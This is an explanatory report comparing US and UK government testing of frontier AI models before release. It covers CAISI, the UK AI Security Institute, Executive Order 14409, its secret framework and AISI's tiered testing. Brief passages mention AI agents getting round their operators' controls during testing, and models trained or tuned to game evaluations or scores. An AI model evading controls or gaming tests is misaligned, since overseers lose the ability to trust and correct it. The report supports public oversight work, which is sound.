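# Government testing of AI models before release: the US and UK approaches compared

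## What government testing before release is, and how both countries came to it

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model by people outside the developer's team before the model is released to the public. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government scientists do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, but most documents use the older name. Both bodies examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They look mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as skill at cyber-attacks or useful knowledge of biological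 and chemical weapons. Developers provide the models by agreement, and no law in either country requires them to.

Vetting is the general word for government review of an AI model before the public can use it. It covers both tests whose results go to the developer as advice and tests that can keep the model off the market. Whether a government should test models is a separate question from what it may do with the results. Someone can want every frontier model tested without wanting officials to decide which ones go on sale.

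### Four arrangements

Under voluntary testing, a developer chooses whether to give the government access to a model. It breaks no law if it refuses, or if it releases the model against the testers' advice. CAISI works this way. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do without them.

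Compulsory reporting legally requires the developer to give the government certain information, including the results of its own tests. Government staff do not need access to the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created such a requirement, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compulsory testing means the law requires an evaluation before release. The only American examples are proposals. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

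Licensing, or preclearance, is a rule that nobody may release a model until the government approves it. The United States has such a rule for new drugs, which a company may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Neither country licenses AI models. President Trump's executive order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not go as far as licensing.

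Licensing differs most from the other arrangements when the government is slow. If testing is voluntary and the testers run out of time, the developer releases the model anyway. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait for approval, so an understaffed agency can block a release by doing nothing. Compulsory testing could have either result, depending on whether the law sets a deadline.

These legal categories do not always match practice. According to the same Congressional Research Service briefing, the Trump administration required Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that saw this happen probably does not feel free to decline "voluntary" testing.

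### The case for vetting and the case against

The main case for vetting begins with the developers' conflict of interest. They profit from a release and, without outside testing, also judge whether it is safe. In an October 2023 speech reported by Tech Monitor, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), added that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the companies' results. Governments also have knowledge that companies may lack. To judge whether a model gives real help to a weapon-maker, a tester has to know which steps weapon-makers usually fail at, and much of that knowledge is classified. Finally, some harms cannot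 be reversed after release. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and withdrawing a model does not undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

The main case against vetting starts with the delay it causes. While officials test a model, the public cannot use it, including people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Eastern Eye recalled that when Britain founded its institute, critics feared it would slow innovation or duplicate work the companies already did. The delay is harder to justify if tests do not reliably predict harm, and DSIT conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not show the limits of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work. If so, a clean result may give false reassurance, and a worrying one may reflect conditions that no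 ordinary user would encounter. Opponents also distrust the discretion that vetting gives politicians. An official who can delay a release can use that power to punish a critic or to change what a model tells people about politics. The Congressional Research Service also warns that keeping sensitive details about models together in federal systems may attract attackers.

### Bletchley and the two institutes

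Britain had a testing team before the US did. Its Frontier AI Taskforce spent four months of 2023 assembling people who could evaluate frontier models, and on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A day earlier, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) had set out plans for a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. As well as testing models, the US institute was to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

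At the summit, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk the day before, but it is not on the list of participants in the testing session. Under the terms set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in making sure that frontier models "developed within their countries" are evaluated by outsiders before and after deployment.

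That wording suited the US government better than the UK government, since most of the companies were American. The UK got its access by asking for it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's existing "privileged access" to their models and called the deal a landmark. But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that nobody had made clear which models governments would test, or when. The agreement was also voluntary, although Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably follow, according to Bracknell News' *AI safety institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

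Ministers wanted the new institute to provide early warning and to help the companies and government make better-informed decisions. DSIT did not make it a regulator, and it would not designate any model as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The paper named four areas for the first evaluations: misuse of a model's capabilities (cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, disinformation), effects on society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

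### Order 14110 and the 2024 agreements

The American institute was set up alongside a legal duty that had no British counterpart. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing a powerful "dual-use" model (Federal Register, 2023). This requirement, in section 4.2, rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which staff or contractors attack a model to find its flaws.

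Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected the fear that a small specialised model could help with pathogens.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the duty covered the results of whatever tests a company had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, so a company that had tested little had little to report. Companies still had no common test standard to meet when the administration began to apply the rule in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before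 release. Section 4.2 gave the government information to help it judge this, but no power to prevent a model's release.

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. It also agreed to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the memoranda were not legally binding.

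Two joint tests followed that autumn. The institutes first examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They then examined OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December and covered in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The word "joint" overstates how closely they worked on the Claude model, for which they ran "separate but complementary tests" (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results*, 2024) on biological, cyber, software and safety questions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on that model on 19 November, four weeks after its release, so only insiders knew the governments' findings when it came out.

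President Trump rescinded order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the reporting duty, the legally binding part of the American system, after less than fifteen months. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, introduced under the previous president, remained in place and became the basis for the 2026 agreements.

### Two new names in 2025

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other, the British one first. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as promising that the institute's work "won't change". The same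 release rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been among the evaluation priorities of 2023, so Kyle's assurance holds for the cyber and weapons testing but not for the study of social harms. He also announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services, which gave the government a second relationship with a company whose models it tests.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. His language was far more combative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented the change as a pro-innovation reform and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The institute's tasks changed less than this rhetoric suggested. The department said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers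 and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's reading is more accurate for pre-release testing, since CAISI kept the same method and much the same list of dangers. Carvao's fits the rest of the remit, because an agency founded to work on safety and trust was also given the job of defending an industry's interests overseas.

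The administration decided in favour of testing in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* observed that the plan's drafters shied away from the word "safety" but still wanted CAISI to evaluate models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks", which Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. Just Security also thought that CAISI would need adequate resources and a statutory basis to do this work, but Congress had not passed such a statute by May 2026.

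### Mythos and the spring of 2026

For most of the following year, testing before release was a technical arrangement that drew little political attention. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, made it a political question again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, reports appeared at the start of May 2026 that the Trump administration, prompted by Mythos, was considering an executive order to make pre-release review mandatory. This would be stricter than the previous administration's reporting duty, which the Trump administration had revoked at the start of its term.

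CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after those reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals to fit the Action Plan, so five large American developers were now voluntarily giving the government early access. Tom's Hardware described the five as all the major US frontier labs, although Meta is not among them.

The government was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, a move that a federal judge called "Orwellian". The administration had also just pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days; the Washington Post reported that White House officials were uneasy about his past at Anthropic. These events gave the worry about discretion a concrete basis by the time officials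 were drafting an order, though they don't show that politics shaped any test result. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed order 14409, which set up a voluntary review.

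## How the United States selects and reviews models

An unreleased American model can reach government testers by two voluntary routes. Order 14409 created the first, which centers on the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and is meant to identify models that are good at hacking. The second is a set of agreements between CAISI and individual companies, which also cover biological and chemical weapons. The government has published very little about how the two routes connect.

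### What the order sets up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a three-page order printed in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the review. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA director, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had to consult White House advisers and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST.

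These officials first had to set up a classified benchmarking process to test AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't state the threshold or describe the tests. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model has qualified without learning which tasks put it above the threshold.

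The NSA director makes the determination, but must first consult the National Cyber Director (a White House post), the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about where the threshold should lie, so it could mean setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The director is not required to consult the commerce secretary. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's most experienced model testers, helps design the process but has no guaranteed say in the determination.

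Under the computing threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a company could work out before training began whether its model would qualify. Capability is a better guide to danger, since a small model with excellent hacking skills would fall below a computing threshold. But a company can't calculate in advance how its model will do on a secret test, so it has to ask the government. The voluntary framework that officials had to design lets developers do this while a model is still under development.

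If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The access comes with protections for the developer covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk (theft or leaks by people with authorised access). The Congressional Research Service thinks participation could still expose a company to more probing questions about its model's architecture and training data, and about its own red-team results.

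The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before its wider release. This lets a bank or power company, for example, use the model to find vulnerabilities in its own software before criminals have the same tool. For the same purpose, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order doesn't set criteria for choosing trusted partners or a procedure for handling disagreements between the company and the government over a partner.

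Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Lawfare, the drafters added this disclaimer because they expected people to call the review a back-door licensing scheme. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not affect their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

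### What the 30 days count back from

Many accounts misstate when the government gets its 30 days of access. Forlini (2026) writes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers submit models up to 30 days before public release, and most press summaries say something similar. Under the order, the period instead comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service and IAPS correctly report. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

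Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partner banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, government access could begin on 2 August, giving officials 30 days with the model before the banks get it. On the mistaken reading, government access would begin on 1 September, the same day as the banks' access, so officials would have no head start. The public release in this example comes 60 days after the government's first access, rather than the 30 days implied by the mistaken reading. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

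Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers one week, or nothing, still complies with the order. The order does not cover a company that wants to release a model publicly without a partner stage.

### The May draft

The length of this window was the main dispute during drafting. In the week of 18 May 2026, the White House showed companies a draft that gave the government up to 90 days. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported that some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

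The text of that draft made access voluntary, though sources disagree on this. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models, but it relied on leaked descriptions of the draft. Officials had reportedly considered mandatory review earlier in the month. Politico published the seven-page text on 22 May, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, describes voluntary access and quotes the same disclaimer of licensing that appears in the signed order.

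Reporters also gave different figures for the window. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days", while the New York Times reported between 14 and 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Gizmodo's figure of "up to 90 days" is the most reliable because Gizmodo had the document, though more than one draft may have been circulating.

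Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. He told reporters that the order could have been "a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His reason for changing his mind is disputed. The Washington Post, as summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, attributed the decision to phone calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. Musk called this false, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to the president only after the decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Politico also reported the call from Sacks, which neither denial covers.

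Sacks at first indicated that he could accept the draft, but he raised a late objection that a voluntary system might become mandatory in practice and that future administrations might abuse it. This worry was reasonable even though the draft disclaimed licensing, because the next president could replace the executive order. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, so the industry was not united against it.

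The order that Trump signed on 2 June kept many of the draft's features, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted, but shortened the 90-day window to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) treats the 30 days as a compromise between the 90 that national security officials had sought and the two weeks that industry executives preferred. It also reports a claim that Sacks and an official of the National Economic Council secured the voluntary framework and the ban on licensing. Both were already in the May text, so if Sacks did secure them, he did so before the planned signing was cancelled, and the cancellation can explain only the shorter window.

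### The framework of August 2026

The order left most of the working detail to the voluntary framework. A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies at a staff-level meeting, according to Forlini.

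What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose parameters the developer keeps to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
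- During the 30-day review the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

If this account is right, the framework changes the order's selection rule in two ways. The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone, whereas "national security risks" could also include biology or chemistry. The order also treats open and closed models alike, while the framework leaves open models out and specifies that nothing in it should restrict one after its release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going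 to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose makers have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. That doesn't explain why an American company that plans to publish its model's parameters should avoid a review that its closed competitors undergo, even though an open release can't be undone. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage, and the exclusion of open models looks like one.

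Officials have good reason to prefer near-final models, because tests on an early version may not reflect the product that customers get. But the later officials receive a model, the less time the developer has to fix any problems they find.

The administration has not published the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to read. The White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies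 the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the questions outsiders could not answer: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that it has been published since then.

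### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's channel is older and better known, partly because NIST announced it. The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let government evaluators test models before and after release. They also allow testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Classified testing matters for weapons questions, where the test material may be secret. Evaluators from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security, so a biologist or nuclear specialist elsewhere in government can examine a model without their agency needing a separate agreement with the developer.

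When a model with its safeguards in place refuses to write an attack program, a tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model is unable to write one or has only been trained to decline. CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards, which allow its testers to tell the difference. But these versions are more dangerous than the product on sale, so evaluators also need to test the safeguards separately before they can say much about the risk to the public.

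The American authorities did not disclose the new terms of their renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, or which models they had tested, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI, however, confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public launch.

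Outsiders can't check CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, and CAISI has not said how many of them involved unreleased models. CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test without an agreement with the developer. The count is therefore not evidence that CAISI tested 40 American models before their release.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days. Gold and Holmes noticed on 21 May that it was missing, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the department gave no explanation. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed. In July, Google said it had given the government another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

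### How the two channels fit together

| | Order 14409 | CAISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above a classified threshold; closed models only, according to Axios | Those the companies provide; full terms unpublished |
| Dangers | Cyber-attack in the order; "national security risks" in the reported framework | Cyber-attack, biological and chemical weapons |
| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director makes the determination | CAISI, with other agencies through TRAINS |
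| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release; no published limit |
| Early access for outsiders | Yes, for trusted partners | None announced |

The order and the CAISI agreements overlap heavily. A closed model with strong hacking skills from any of the five companies that have signed with CAISI could fall under both. The order does not mention CAISI by name, and its only link to the agency is the duty to consult the commerce secretary through NIST.

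Semafor reported that the August framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, which would formalise existing practice. Some officials were more critical and believed that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Decoder had noted surprise that the May draft gave the Treasury a lead role in work that usually falls to CISA and NIST.

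CAISI's staff probably do some of the technical work for the order's review, since they have the experience and the relationships with companies, but no public document confirms it. It is also unknown whether a developer that has submitted a model to CAISI must submit it again under the order, whether CAISI's results count towards the classified threshold, and what happens if CAISI finds a biological danger in a model cleared under the cyber benchmark.

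### What CAISI may publish

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those officials. According to Gizmodo's summary, the directive came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

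The Journal is a credible newspaper, but its report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House has neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to ask that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". His letter, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), cites the Journal as its source for the restriction, so it adds no evidence that the report is true. Transformer states the restriction as fact, but it doesn't name an official either. It is unclear whether completing the framework in August ended the pause.

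Budd's argument against his own administration's secrecy was partly about competition. He wrote that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

If there was a pause, it did not extend to general guidance. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) get round their operators' controls during training or testing. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI wrote the guidance with the NSA's AI centre and drew on its own experience of running secure tests on frontier models.

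That guidance used CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The NSA's centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Unlike the June 2025 renaming, this one came from a general rule on wording, and nothing indicates that it changed CAISI's duties.

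### Secrecy and outside checks

There are serious reasons to keep the tests secret. A cyber benchmark consists of tasks that resemble real attacks, and attackers could learn from a published list what the government considers most dangerous. Published tasks also end up in training data, so a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it. A detailed report on what a new model can do might even help criminals choose which model to use.

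This applies to the test material and some of the results, but much less to the rules of the process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts both pre-release review and classified testing, and uses export controls as a model for deciding what to publish and what to classify. For decades the US government published the technical limits above which encryption or computing hardware needed a licence, but kept its own assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government would examine their products. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Companies would have some chance to tune their models around a public screen, but the classified benchmark would remain as a second test.

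Secrecy also makes it harder to notice mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with technical expertise outside the process can catch an error. Under the order, the NSA shares the work of designing the standard with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA director makes the determination, and the officials the director consults all belong to the same administration. The director might mistakenly designate a harmless model and delay its release to partners, or mistakenly pass a dangerous one, and in both cases the evidence would stay classified.

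As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by MITRE. They have secure buildings and staff with experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would act as third-party assessors, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It acknowledges that another layer would take time and resources, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

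Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. They could still catch technical errors, such as a badly designed task or a model tested without the right tools, because a contractor can point those out without challenging its sponsor's policy. They would protect less well against political pressure, which would need a check from outside the executive branch, such as Congress or the courts.

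The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. At present the choice of partners is open to favouritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything of the kind. A published rule limiting early access to, say, hospitals, banks, utilities and security researchers would make such favouritism much harder without revealing anything about the classified tests.

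## How the UK AI Security Institute obtains and tests models

AISI chooses the models it wants to examine and gets them through agreements with developers, who can refuse. Britain has no equivalent of the NSA director's determination.

### A team inside a ministry

No act of Parliament created AISI or gives it powers, so it can't demand a model or stop a release. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by AISI, calls AISI's work "a secondary check" and offers developers no warranty that AISI's feedback is accurate. The British party to the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* is the technology secretary, "acting on behalf of the Crown", rather than the institute.

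Ministers are now breaking up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that responsibility for AISI would move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so the same department will be responsible for testing AI models and for getting officials to use similar products. Because AISI has no statutory basis, a later prime minister could move it again or close it without a change in the law.

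### The agreements

Google DeepMind's 36-month memorandum promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is looser, stating that cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information. Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said that the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, all include commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft entered a partnership with AISI in May 2026 on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, according to AISI's *Blog*.

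As their titles suggest, these memoranda are mostly about the economic opportunities of AI, so the government now has the same double relationship with these companies as with Anthropic. The OpenAI memorandum states that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions.

### Which model, and which version

AISI said in February 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, based mainly on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. By October 2024, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it was concentrating on systems likely to match or beat the best existing general-purpose model. It still used training computing power to predict which systems would do so, and acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems.

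AISI has to estimate which models warrant testing before it has tested them, whereas the American order starts with a classified benchmark. AISI also considers openly released systems, which the American framework reportedly leaves out. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

AISI also has to decide which version of a model to test. In 2024 it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final product for the results to apply to it. That would give testers more time, but AISI said that how to define "similar enough" was an open scientific question. The American officials who reportedly want near-final models face the same trade-off. AISI has since published results from testing a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved before the model's release.

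A model can become more dangerous after release, so AISI listed changes that could justify a new test. These include connecting the model to web search, letting customers retrain it, and outsiders discovering a new way around its safeguards.

### The access AISI asks for

An ordinary customer reaches a model through a chat window or a programming interface, with all its safeguards running. AISI's 2024 account says good testing needs much more:

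- A "helpful only" version, which lacks the public version's training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the public version itself.
- The ability to switch the other safeguards on and off.
- Fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on a particular subject and see whether hidden ability comes out.
- Regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluation staff, including the results of internal tests and details of the safeguards planned for release.

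This statement described what evaluators need, but not all companies had agreed to provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI later came close on some points. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, says that they provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and safeguard details.

AISI also withholds information about its tests from developers. It wants guarantees that they won't log its test sessions, because a company that recorded the questions could train its next model to answer them well or to refuse only those questions. But a developer that can't see how AISI reached a worrying result has less reason to believe it and less information for fixing the problem. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it and the developers still had to work out how much to share.

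### The testing period

When a launch is imminent, AISI may have little time with a model, so it tries to finish most of the work before the model arrives. Staff write down the experiments, the scoring rules and even a draft report that includes the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can criticise the plan while there is still time to change it. Staff leave only the final prompts and technical settings until they have the model. AISI calls this preregistration, after the practice in medicine and psychology of fixing a study's design before collecting data.

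A testing plan fixed in advance suits the dangers AISI expects. AISI also designed three tiers of testing for unexpected dangers. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | Used when | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | AISI needs a quick reading across many areas | Automated questions and tasks | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tier 1 suggests a relevant advance on the best earlier model | Custom elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
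| 3, elevated | The model's ability has jumped, or Tier 2 findings cause concern | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it software tools or trying many prompts. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, using harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

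Running all three tiers in sequence on a worrying model could take AISI more than a month, longer than the 30 days in the American order. In 2024 AISI described the tiers as a work in progress and its "ideal end state". It did not yet know how often the cheap tests would miss something the expensive ones would catch, which matters because a model wrongly cleared in Tier 1 would not go on to Tier 2.

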